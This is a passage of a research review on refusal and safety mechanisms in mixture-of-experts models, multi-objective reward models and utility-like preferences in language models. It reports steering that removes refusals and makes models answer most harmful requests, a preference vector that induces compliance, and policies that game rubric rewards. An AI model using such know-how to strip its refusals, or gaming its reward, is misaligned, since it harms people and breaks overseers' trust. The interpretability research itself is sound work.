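Evidence that experts specialise by topic includes *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (Do, Le and Tran, 2026). Boosting the one expert most associated with mathematics in each of ten models raised maths scores in all ten, by 3% to 45%. The comparison was with the unmodified models, so it doesn't show that boosting a different expert would have helped less.

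Zhuo and colleagues also found experts that specialize by topic at layer 30. They used a language model to describe the features that each expert mainly drives, label the experts and sort them into domains. Of the 128 experts, 28 fell under computing and 20 under mathematics and reasoning. For one Java expert, 86.7% of the sampled features concerned Java, compared with 1.9% for the other experts. But 36 experts handled the form of the text, particular languages, or names and identifiers, and one combined coding algorithms with musculoskeletal fitness.

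Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* that experts specialise in narrow tasks. One expert, for example, promotes closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. They divided the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 groups and measured how far the words each expert promoted departed from the average for its layer. In late layers, the experts looked far more specialised with 5,000 groups than with 10. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how narrow the categories are, since "Java" and "closing a LaTeX bracket" are both much narrower than "code".

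Other results are evidence against the idea that each expert has a single job. *RouterInterp* (2026) examined the features that predict when the router will choose a given expert. In two models, each expert's features fell into about 11 separate clusters on average. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that there is no reason to expect routing to follow human categories unless the model is explicitly trained to do so.

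Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, found a "standing committee" of two to five experts that received up to 70.5% of a layer's routing weight across all subjects. Its members responded to words such as "Which", "Suppose" and "the". It has little in common with Wentworth's committee, because the experts' outputs are summed and no expert can veto another's. When the researchers suppressed the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time, correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12% for the layers they highlight. They did not suppress random experts for comparison.

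The model can often do without the experts its router selects. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) reports that removing seven of the eight active experts from any one of five early and middle layers of OLMoE, a small open model, raised its average prediction loss by less than 0.083. In the last layer, removing two raised the loss by 0.155. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) tested experts linked to particular concepts, such as religion and clock times. Removing one did not reliably harm the model's handling of the linked concept more than removing a matched expert did, perhaps because other experts compensated.

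*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) applied a stricter test. The researchers grouped experts into families by their routing, fixed each family's supposed role in advance, and compared the effect of removing a family with that of removing the same number of random experts. Most of the apparent modules failed the test, and the only clear success was a family for Arabic. The amount of text the router sent to a family did not predict how important or selective that family was. So an expert that runs often on harmful requests may have nothing to do with refusing them.

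### The search for safety experts

Several researchers have nevertheless used routing to identify "safety experts", which the router selects more often for harmful requests than for harmless ones. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) tests whether such experts hold the refusal signal in GPT-OSS-20B, Mixtral and OLMoE.

Steering the residual stream against refusal made the models answer 66% to 94% of 100 harmful test requests. Steering with a direction taken from one expert's output recovered an average of 78% of that success rate when the researchers could choose the expert from any layer. The average fell to 54% when they had to use the layer and token position that worked best for the whole stream.

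These percentages include requests that the models would have answered anyway. OLMoE answered 64% of the requests without steering or safety instructions, which would already count as a 71% recovery. The table averages the published results over three sets of instructions. Its "adjusted" columns subtract the unsteered success rate from both sides of the comparison.

| Model | Free location | Free, adjusted | Fixed location | Fixed, adjusted |
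|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75% | 74% | 46% | 45% |
| Mixtral | 72% | 68% | 20% | −4% |
| OLMoE | 89% | 78% | 97% | 93% |

After the adjustment, the overall averages are about 73% and 45%. At the fixed location, a single expert's direction worked almost as well as the whole stream's in OLMoE but had no effect in Mixtral.

A high recovery doesn't mean that the expert normally causes refusals, because every expert reads the same residual stream and its output can carry information about harm that earlier layers computed. Removing refusals also did not always produce answers. At the fixed location, steered GPT-OSS refused only 3% of requests but answered 38%, and the remaining replies were incoherent or irrelevant.

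Routing statistics were a poor guide to which experts' directions would work. In GPT-OSS without safety instructions, directions from the supposed safety experts led the model to answer 32% of requests on average, compared with 12% for directions from other, randomly chosen experts. In OLMoE, the two groups did not differ significantly. In Mixtral with safety instructions, the random experts' directions worked better. Marbut and colleagues suggest that routing may pick out experts that detect harm, while other experts produce the refusal.

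They also suggest that refusal has two sources, one stored in the experts and another that attention draws from the instructions. Their evidence is that recovery at the fixed location, averaged over methods using one expert and methods using all of a layer's experts, was 76% without safety instructions and under 50% with them. Much of this drop occurs because the unsteered success rates were higher without the instructions. Subtracting those rates leaves a fall from about 56% to 42%, which supports a second source less strongly.

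*RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) found that refusing and complying mostly use the same experts, which is evidence against the idea that a model refuses by routing requests to a refusing expert. In three models, a refusal and a compliant reply to the same harmful request used more similar experts than refusals of two different requests did. Routing also changed little when the researchers altered coding or translation requests to induce refusals. Routing does differ somewhat between harmful and harmless requests. On a scale where identical routing scores 0, pairs matched for topic and structure differed by 0.10, compared with about 0.23 for random pairs. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) likewise found that benign and harmful prompts shared most experts, though it tested only ten prompts of each kind.

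Training can still teach a model to block harm by displacement. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave OLMoE ordinary safety training, which updates every parameter. Before this training, 10% to 47% of the model's replies to disguised harmful requests were harmless. Afterwards, 99% to 100% were. When the researchers made the trained model use the original model's routing for each request, the figure dropped to between 54% and 61%. Much of the training's effect therefore came from sending these requests to different experts, and the rest came from changes elsewhere in the model.

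When choosing which experts to retrain, Liang and colleagues favor those that run more often when a disguised request succeeds. Restoring the retrained experts to their old values cut harmless replies from 100% to 31%, while restoring random experts cut them only to 92%. This control is weak because training had left most of the random experts unchanged. The reverse experiment provides better evidence, since inserting only the retrained experts into the original model raised harmless replies from 10% to 74%. A limited group of experts can therefore produce most of a trained refusal, though this doesn't show that ordinary training concentrates refusal in the same way.

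### A writer and an opposer in Sarvam-30B

In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) investigated why multilingual models often answer harmful requests in other languages that they would refuse in English. They traced refusal through both the experts and the attention layers of Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. Each of the model's 18 expert layers runs 6 of 128 experts for each token, plus a shared expert that is always on.

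The model detects harm in all six languages tested. At layer 11, the harm directions for the five Indian languages had cosine similarities of about 0.95 with one another and 0.90 with the English direction. The English signal was stronger, with a length of 37.4 compared with 22 to 25 for the others. The change that accompanies refusal was almost perpendicular to the harm direction, much as in dense models (those without routed experts). This change was largest in the final layers.

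The harm signal nevertheless influences refusal. Adding the harm direction at layer 10 during a single pass raised the log-probability of a refusal token by 1.7 at that layer, but the gain had vanished by the output. Adding it at every step while the model wrote its reply turned 65% of wrongly answered harmful requests into refusals. A random direction of the same size made the model refuse about 13% of the harmful requests. The harm direction also made it refuse 4% of harmless requests. In this model, recognised harm seems to lead to refusal over many tokens.

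Kompella and Mahajan estimated how much each component raises or lowers the refusal token's logit by multiplying the component's output by the logit's sensitivity to that output. At layer 18, the last in the model, the experts contributed +9.5 and attention −8.9, while all other layers were near zero. The researchers call the experts a writer and the attention layer an opposer.

Opposers also occur in models without experts. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) found components that write against the refusal direction. Reblitz-Richardson found that one of the ten attention heads with the largest effects on the refusal direction writes against it.

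Kompella and Mahajan next changed the strength of each part. They counted the harmful requests that the model had wrongly answered before but now refused, and used perplexity on ordinary text to measure damage to the model's fluency.

| Change at layer 18 | Became refusals | Perplexity relative to normal |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output halved | 54% | 1.09 |
| Attention output quartered | 37% | 1.92 |
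| Expert output doubled | 50%, with degraded text | 2.16 |
| Shared expert tripled | 0% | 23.7 |
| Eight attention heads edited | 3% | 1.01 |
| Four attention heads removed | 0% | 0.94 |

Halving the attention output worked best by far, and the model refused only 1 of 35 harmless requests. The edits to individual heads had no apparent effect, since the model refused 3% of these requests without any edit. The researchers judged most replies in the head tests before the model had finished them, so they could have missed a small effect.

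The successful edit suggests that the requests had triggered a refusal signal that something else outweighed, as would happen in a weighted sum. The attention layer does not veto refusal either. The writer's contribution of +9.5 and the opposer's of −8.9 come from requests that the model refused, so the opposer was active without preventing refusal.

The two parts are less separate than their names suggest, because attention adds its output to the residual stream before the experts in the same layer receive it. Halving attention's output therefore also changes the experts' input and which of them run. The attention layer must also do more than hold back refusal. If that were its only role, quartering its output should have produced more refusals than halving it, but quartering produced fewer and nearly doubled the perplexity.

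Routing might explain why the shared harm signal leads to fewer refusals in some languages. For each language, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts in each layer whose use correlated most with harm. At layer 11, the English list shared five to seven experts with the list for each Indian language, but at layer 18 it shared two at most. The researchers think the model may use different late experts in each language to turn recognised harm into a refusal. But the overlap at layer 18 is no greater than chance, which is also what we would expect if late routing no longer tracked harm and the lists were mostly noise.

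### A partial replication in Qwen3-30B-A3B

Kompella and Mahajan repeated parts of the analysis in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The model again answered more harmful requests in Indian languages (28%) than in English (7%). A late expert layer, layer 47, again wrote refusal, contributing +10.2, and attention at layer 40 opposed it, contributing −10.2.

The opposition may work differently in the two models. Another method counts only what a component adds directly to the refusal token's logit. In Sarvam, it gave +2.5 for the last expert layer and −2.0 for the attention before it. These are again nearly equal in size, which is consistent with attention simply subtracting from the total. In Qwen, the direct method found almost no contribution from attention, so the opposer must act through later layers, perhaps by changing what the writer computes. It could therefore be a gate, but the sensitivity estimate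 describes only small changes and can't distinguish a gate from a sum.

Weakening the opposer in Qwen left perplexity unchanged, but the paper gives no refusal rate for this edit. Strengthening the writer raised refusals by 24 percentage points, to 59%, and perplexity to 1.20 times normal. Strengthening it further did not increase refusals, and beyond three times normal strength the text became incoherent. The researchers attribute Qwen's limited response to its lack of an always-on expert, and say that editing Sarvam's shared expert changes behaviour with little damage. Their own table contradicts the claim about Sarvam, since tripling the shared expert's strength produced no refusals and ruined the text.

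Kompella and Mahajan acknowledge that their comparison of the edits is only approximate, because they measured different edits on different sets of requests. The result for doubling the experts comes from only six requests. They also ran Qwen without written reasoning, so they could not test whether its refusal builds up over many tokens as Sarvam's does.

Doubling the output of Sarvam's writer expert is the closest either experiment comes to testing outbidding, but it also damaged the generated text, which makes the result hard to interpret. By the sensitivity estimate, the doubled writer should have contributed 19 against the opposer's 8.9, more than enough to produce clear refusals if nothing else had changed. Increasing the writer's output in small steps and recording the refusal token's logit at each step would show whether refusal grows steadily before the text breaks down.

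## Reward models with several heads

Nobody writes the rule by which a trained language model combines competing considerations, so researchers have to infer it. Developers do write such rules for the reward models used to train language models, and some of these rules include an explicit veto. A language model trained with such a reward model may or may not develop a veto itself.

A reward model is a network that scores responses in place of human judges. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people first compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. Developers then train the reward model to predict these preferences, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula

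P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)),

where R is the score and σ converts the difference into a probability. Finally, the language model in training, called the policy, writes responses, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

A reward model's score comes from a reward head, an output layer that replaces the one used to score possible next tokens. A single score doesn't show how much each quality contributed to it. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a score that depends 40% on helpfulness and 60% on length, which would favour needlessly long responses. Human judgments are also more consistent when people rate one quality at a time. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), annotators agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of safety comparisons,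 but on only 61.7% of overall preferences. Some developers therefore train several heads, or several whole reward models, and then need a rule for combining the scores.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

ArmoRM, the reward model that Wang and colleagues built, has 19 heads for objectives such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small gating network reads the prompt x and assigns each objective a weight gᵢ(x). The score for a response y is

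R(x, y) = Σ gᵢ(x) rᵢ′(x, y), where every gᵢ(x) ≥ 0 and the weights sum to 1.

Most of the heads' scores rose with length, so Wang and colleagues replaced each score rᵢ with an adjusted score rᵢ′ = rᵢ − βᵢr_verbose, where r_verbose is the verbosity score. They chose each βᵢ so that the adjusted score had no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset.

The safety weight should be large for a prompt that could easily lead to an unsafe response and small for a maths problem. For any single prompt, however, the rule is a weighted sum in which one point of safety is worth g_safety/g_help points of helpfulness. The gating network does not take the response as input, so it cannot raise the safety weight when a harmless question gets a dangerous answer.

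A safety score can also be the sum of several heads' outputs. *ENCORE* (2025) gives each safety rule its own head and weights the more reliable rules more heavily.

### A switch to the safety score

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The developers thought that a single model would struggle to choose the better response and also tell adversarial prompts from safe ones. They combined the two scores with a switch:

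R = R_safety if the prompt is tagged as risky or R_safety < 0.15, and R = R_help otherwise.

This comes closer to a veto, because the helpfulness score has no effect once the safety score falls below 0.15. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that the threshold flagged were unsafe, but it flagged only 55% of the unsafe responses. If it misses the same share in training, nearly half of the unsafe responses to untagged prompts are scored on helpfulness alone.

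The switch also doesn't guarantee that a safe response gets a higher reward than an unsafe one. On an untagged prompt, an unsafe response with a safety score of 0.10 gets a reward of 0.10, while a safe but nearly useless one with a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets 0.05. The unsafe response ranks higher because the rule compares scores from two different scales. Meta rescales the scores afterwards, but that doesn't change their order.

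### A limit on average cost

Dai and colleagues trained a reward model R for helpfulness and a cost model C for harm, with positive costs for harmful responses and negative costs for harmless ones. Their stated goal was to maximise the average reward subject to

C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and response y.

This would be a true veto, since a single harmful response would break the constraint. But reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee anything about every possible response, so they replaced it with a limit on the average:

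E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0,

where d sets a safety margin. A policy can meet this limit and still write harmful responses. With d = 0, nine responses that each cost −1 can offset one that costs 9.

A multiplier λ enforces the limit. In each round of training, the algorithm improves the policy on the combined objective

E[R(x, y)] − λE[C(x, y)]

and then updates λ, raising it when the average cost is over the limit and lowering it when the average is under. At any moment λ is the same for every response, so each one in effect gets the score R − λC (leaving out constants). An extra unit of cost lowers the score by λ, and λ extra units of reward make up for it. The multiplier therefore sets an exchange rate between helpfulness and harm. The exchange rate moves during training, but at no point does it veto a single response.

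The method can still make harmful responses rare. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, according to human labels. In the last two rounds, the average cost had to stay below −3 instead of 0. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed exchange rates, from 0.01 to 100, and none balanced the two objectives as well as one that changed during training.

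*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that impose stricter limits. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

### Rubrics in which one failure cancels the rest

A rubric is a checklist for judging responses. A language model judges whether a response meets each criterion, so each verdict serves as a reward head. The reward is usually a weighted sum of the verdicts. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), in its instructions for writing rubrics, defines an "essential" criterion as one whose "omission invalidates the response". Under a weighted sum, however, an essential criterion only has a larger weight, so a response can miss it and make up the difference on other criteria.

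Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, describe a real veto, in which failing a critical criterion can cancel the reward from all the others. They give no formula, but Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, write one for a similar rule:

R_veto = R × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₘ.

Here R is the share of the criteria that the response meets, and each s is 1 if the response obeys a particular anti-cheating rule and 0 otherwise. One violation makes the reward zero. Li and colleagues add these rules during training, when they find the policy exploiting a loophole in the rubric.

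Other rubrics differ in what triggers the veto and how much of the reward it affects. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the reward is zero if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly satisfies two. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a confirmed mistake of a listed kind can cancel credit for both the answer and the other criteria. In *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer agents, breaking a strict rule gives a penalty score to only one dimension of the rubric, and the other dimensions can offset it in a weighted sum.

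OpenAI used a softer rule in training GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, multiply a helpfulness score h by a safety score s, both between 0 and 1:

R = h × s.

When the reward R is the product of a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, a response with s = 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is. Above zero, the two scores trade off against each other. For example, a response with h = 0.9 and s = 0.5 gets a reward of 0.45, more than a perfectly safe response (s = 1) with h = 0.4. Ranking such responses by R is the same as ranking them by log h + log s, so the rule has a veto only at zero.

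### Two responses under each rule

Suppose a user asks how to clear a blocked drain. Response A explains in detail how to mix chemicals that give off a toxic gas, and response B suggests a plunger. A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, while B scores 0.3 and 0.9. For the cost rule, let the cost be 0.5 minus the safety score, which gives 0.4 for A and −0.4 for B. The rubric's reward is the helpfulness score unless the response breaks a rule against dangerous advice, as A does.

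| Rule | Response A | Response B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, ordinary prompt (help 0.8, safety 0.2) | 0.74 | 0.42 | A |
| Weighted sum, risky prompt (help 0.2, safety 0.8) | 0.26 | 0.78 | B |
| Switch, untagged prompt | 0.10 | 0.30 | B |
| Switch, tagged prompt | 0.10 | 0.90 | B |
| Average cost, λ = 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.50 | A |
| Average cost, λ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | B |
| Rubric with a veto | 0 | 0.30 | B |
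| Helpfulness times safety | 0.09 | 0.27 | B |

The question sounds harmless, so a gating network whose only input is the prompt might well use the first set of weights and rank the toxic mixture first. Under the cost rule, the order depends on whether λ is above or below 0.75.

Small changes to A reveal another difference between the rules. If A's safety score rises from 0.1 to 0.2, it passes the switch's threshold, and its reward on an untagged prompt jumps from 0.10 to 0.90, which puts it ahead of B. The order stays the same in every other row.

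If A's helpfulness score rises instead, A eventually wins under the cost rule even at λ = 1, where a helpfulness score of 1.2 gives it a total of 0.8 against B's 0.7. This can happen because the rewards in Safe RLHF have no upper limit. Under the second weighted sum, a helpfulness score of 1 would raise A's total only to 0.28. If 1 is the highest possible score, A can never outrank B under this sum, just as it couldn't under a veto. The rubric keeps A's total at zero at any helpfulness score.

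### What the heads share

ArmoRM's heads are separate in the sense that each has its own weights and a label. They all read the same vector, however. As *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) writes it for models of this kind, head k gives the score

rₖ = ⟨wₖ, f(x, y)⟩,

where f is the final activation of the shared network and wₖ is the head's own direction. In ArmoRM, that network came from an earlier reward model with a single score, and Wang and colleagues kept it frozen while they fitted the heads. Training the heads therefore could not have created separate circuits for helpfulness and safety. Any separation further back must already have been there.

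*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared ArmoRM with Skywork-Reward, a model of the same size with one head. The directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity had pairwise cosines of 0.341 to 0.954 in ArmoRM and 0.534 to 0.917 in Skywork-Reward. No pair was close to perpendicular or pointed in opposite directions.

These cosines determine how much an edit of a given size to the final activation can change one score without changing another. If two directions of length one have a cosine of c, moving the activation one unit along the first also raises the second score by c. A researcher can prevent this by removing the part of the edit that lies along the second direction, which leaves 1 − c² of the effect on the first score. That is 88% at a cosine of 0.341 but only 9% at 0.954. In either case, the researcher can make up for the loss with a larger edit. Almost any set of heads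 would therefore pass the test for separate parts at the last step, so passing it is weak evidence that the model evaluates safety and helpfulness separately.

Nadaf also estimated how much each attention and MLP layer contributes to the score. For each of the four qualities, the study used pairs of responses that differ in that quality and listed the ten layers that contributed most. Any two lists shared nine or ten layers in Skywork and six to eight in ArmoRM. Random lists would share one or two. ArmoRM seems to use somewhat different layers for different qualities, but most of the main contributors are the same.

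A layer's direct contribution to the score did not predict its causal importance, which weakens this evidence. Nadaf tested causal importance by swapping activations between the better and worse responses. The average rank correlation between a layer's direct contribution and the effect of swapping it was −0.256 in Skywork and −0.027 in ArmoRM. In one helpfulness pair, the last MLP in Skywork contributed the most to the score, but swapping the first MLP had the largest effect. The swaps covered only one pair of responses per quality.

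Sparse autoencoders could show in more detail whether the safety and helpfulness heads use the same features. If a feature adds the vector dᵢ to the final activation, head k gives it a weight of ⟨wₖ, dᵢ⟩, and these weights can be compared across heads. Nadaf derives the formula but leaves the experiment for later.

Existing work of this kind has other aims. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds an autoencoder into a reward model so that people can trace its score to a few features, but the model gives only one score. *SAFER* (2025) finds safety-related features in a reward model and tests them by using them to corrupt or clean the model's training data. This shows that the features matter for safety, but not that they have no effect on judgments of helpfulness.

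### From the training signal to the policy

The reward model is not part of the finished policy. During training, a veto in the reward can affect the policy only through the scores of the responses the policy writes.

Researchers may be unable to tell from those numbers which rule produced them. Many developers now use an algorithm called GRPO, which samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. Suppose it samples only A and B from the drain example. The rubric gives them 0 and 0.30, and the cost rule with λ = 1 gives them 0.50 and 0.70. After the adjustment, both pairs become −1 and +1, so the rubric's veto and the cost rule train the policy in the same way.

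With more responses, the sizes of the gaps matter too. But a policy that never writes an extremely helpful harmful response is not trained on how to treat one. It could learn a large penalty on harm instead of a veto and earn the same reward. Conversely, a policy trained on a weighted sum might learn a veto, such as refusing whenever it detects a certain word.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) is the closest test of how the rule affects the policy. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to answer medical questions and varied how the rubric's criteria were combined, keeping the criteria's wording fixed in some comparisons. They scored the answers on coverage, using detailed criteria like those used in training, and on appropriateness, using physicians' criteria kept out of training, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

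| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, where a group counts only if all its criteria hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that cancels it | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |

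The policy trained on the weighted sum learned to collect easy points. It answered the prompt "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. The policy trained on rewritten groups wrote about half as much and met both criteria. Length alone doesn't explain the difference, because a weighted-sum policy with 42% shorter responses scored only 27.1 for appropriateness.

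Grouping helps because meeting a criterion no longer earns a fixed amount of credit, so meeting one easy criterion is worth little by itself. If a group has three criteria and the response has an independent 50% chance of meeting each of the other two, meeting the third earns the group's credit only a quarter of the time.

The combination rule therefore changes what the policy does. But the improvement didn't depend on a veto, since partial credit and a single overall score worked about as well as strict groups. The groups' scores also went into a weighted sum, so passing one group could still offset failing another. The study measured only the policy's responses, which don't show how the network computes the decision internally.

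Other studies also compare only behaviour. *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (2025) trained agents with rewards for individual steps as well as for the final outcome. When the rewards simply accumulated, their total rose while the outcome got worse. Gating the step rewards improved the outcome. *Pragma-VL* (2026) trained policies on three kinds of reward model for text and images. The policy trained on a single-head model learned to give stock refusals to harmful and legitimate requests alike. In another of the reward models, helpfulness and harmlessness heads feed a third head, which predicts a weighted score and contains no explicit veto.

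Strict gates can also make training harder. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, reports that a policy stopped gaming its reward once it got credit for good habits only when its answers were correct, but warns that a policy that almost never succeeds at a task learns nothing from the gated rewards. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), rewards with a hard threshold for applying a length penalty made training unstable and responses too short, and multiplying the terms worked better.

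Yuan and colleagues compared two otherwise matched models, one trained to refuse risky requests and the other trained with OpenAI's product reward. The second was safer on requests that could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about as safe on openly malicious ones. But the first model was rewarded for correctly refusing or complying, while the second was rewarded for the safety and helpfulness of its response, with the two scores multiplied. The gain may therefore come from judging the response instead of the request, and not from the multiplication.

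No known study has trained the same policy under a weighted sum and under a veto and then compared the two networks internally. Reblitz-Richardson found that post-training built most of OLMo-3's refusal gate, but this finding doesn't isolate the effect of the combination rule. A direct test would strengthen the objectives competing with the block in both policies and check whether they override it only in the policy trained under the weighted sum.

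## Choices that fit a single utility scale

A model that valued everything on one scale would have consistent preferences. If it preferred a horse to a kayak and a kayak to a parrot, it would also prefer the horse to the parrot. One number per option would largely predict all its decisions. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for this pattern in 23 language models and found it most clearly in the largest. Their results are the best evidence for scalar evaluation, the alternative to separate evaluators with vetoes.

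### From pairwise choices to a scale

Mazeika and colleagues wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. In each prompt, they described two outcomes, asked the model which it would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". They usually repeated each prompt ten times and also swapped the order of the options, to estimate the probability that the model would choose one outcome over the other.

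They then fitted a random-utility model, in which the value of each option varies from one choice to the next. In their version, the Thurstonian model, option x has an average utility μₓ and a standard deviation σₓ, and

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the scaled difference into a probability. Suppose the horse has an average utility of 1, the kayak 0 and the parrot −1, and every σ² is 0.5, so that the square root equals 1. The model should choose the horse over the kayak 84% of the time, the kayak over the parrot 84% of the time, and the horse over the parrot 98% of the time. If it chose the parrot over the horse 60% of the time instead, its preferences would run in a circle, and no set of averages could fit them.

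The formula can easily fit choices among three options because it has more adjustable numbers than there are pairs. With 500 options, it has 1,000 adjustable numbers for 124,750 pairs, so a good fit is evidence that the choices follow a single utility scale. The fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately in larger models, and in the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples had circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. The utility that larger models assigned to a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its prizes. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

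The evidence closest to additive combination comes from varying quantities. For N units of a good, such as N lives saved in one country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b.

According to these curves, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Any exchange rate implies that enough of one good can outweigh another, which a veto would prevent. However, the researchers dropped any good that the curve fitted poorly, and a threshold could cause a poor fit.

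### Directions that predict and change preferences

Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict an outcome's utility from a model's activations as it processed a description of that outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. This shows that the activations contain information about utility, but not that the model uses it to choose.

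In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B choose which of two tasks to complete, from a pool of 6,000 that included maths, coding, fiction and harmful requests. They trained a probe on the utilities derived from these choices, which gave them a preference vector. The probe's predictions correlated at 0.87 with the utilities of new tasks and at 0.83 with those of tasks on topics left out of its training.

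The researchers then added the vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. Depending on the sign and strength, the model chose the first task between about 1% and 99% of the time. Random directions had no effect. The vector worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other benign. These percentages exclude refusals, where a veto would show, but the refusal rate stayed near its unsteered level.

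Adding the same vector in open-ended conversation made the model comply with many harmful requests that it otherwise refused. Of the refusal experiments, this one comes closest to showing a preference outweighing harm, because the researchers strengthened a general preference for a task instead of removing the refusal direction. However, the vector might instead have made the requests seem less harmful, as might the arguments that reversed GPT-OSS's refusals.

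The result may not generalise. In the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, a probe predicted utilities better, with a correlation of 0.94, but steering with it had no comparable effect. Gilg and colleagues also found several perpendicular directions that track preferences, so they claim only that a preference vector exists, not that it is the model's only scale.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found a similar link between preferences and emotion vectors, the directions that also affected rule-breaking by Mythos Preview. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 all 4,032 ordered pairs of 64 activities, asked it to choose one from each pair, and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud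 elderly people 583.

The "blissful" vector was more active on activities that the model preferred (r = 0.71), and the "hostile" vector on those it avoided (r = −0.74). Adding "blissful" to half of the activities raised their scores by an average of 212 points, which would raise an activity's chance of being chosen over an equally preferred one from 50% to 77%. Adding "hostile" lowered scores by an average of 303 points, which would reduce that chance to 15%. Across 35 emotion vectors, those that correlated more positively with preference also tended to raise scores more when added (r = 0.85).

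A weighted sum would produce shifts like these. But a gain of 212 points is small compared with the 1,882-point gap between fraud and being trusted, and activities can differ in ways an average doesn't show. If a veto applied to unsafe activities, their scores should have changed less than those of other activities.

A utility scale can also predict a model's choices without influencing its other behavior. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted utilities for seven models that predicted 94.4% of new choices. The researchers then asked each model for essays, translations and other work, promising that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. The models could have done better, since work done after a direct appeal for effort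 won 76.8% of comparisons.

Harmful causes affected the work. Even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals, work done for such a cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no stated cause. This may mean that harm influences behaviour through a separate mechanism, or only that these causes were worse than anything on the fitted scales.

### Order, wording and persona

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities hardly changed when they translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors or relabelled the options. But these checks compare averages over many choices, and averaging can make a model look more consistent than it is.

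Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, avoided averaging by reading the probabilities of the two answers directly. They gave five models pairs of moral violations and asked which was worse. Each model faced 12 sets of violations, for 60 in all. The model's majority choices followed a single ranking in 36 sets, but the model followed one at least 90% of the time in only 8. Only 13 sets fitted a general random-utility model, which allows any mixture of rankings. The Thurstonian model is a special case of that model, so the other 47 sets cannot fit a Thurstonian scale exactly, though some might come close.

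Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or whether a ranking existed at all, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, physical harm went from the worst violation to the second least bad when Grok saw the same pairs with the options reversed. Yet when the researchers averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, the averaged answers of four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and the random-utility model.

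Invented numbers show how averaging can do this:

| Choice | First set | Second set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B over C | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| A over C | 30% | 90% | 60% |

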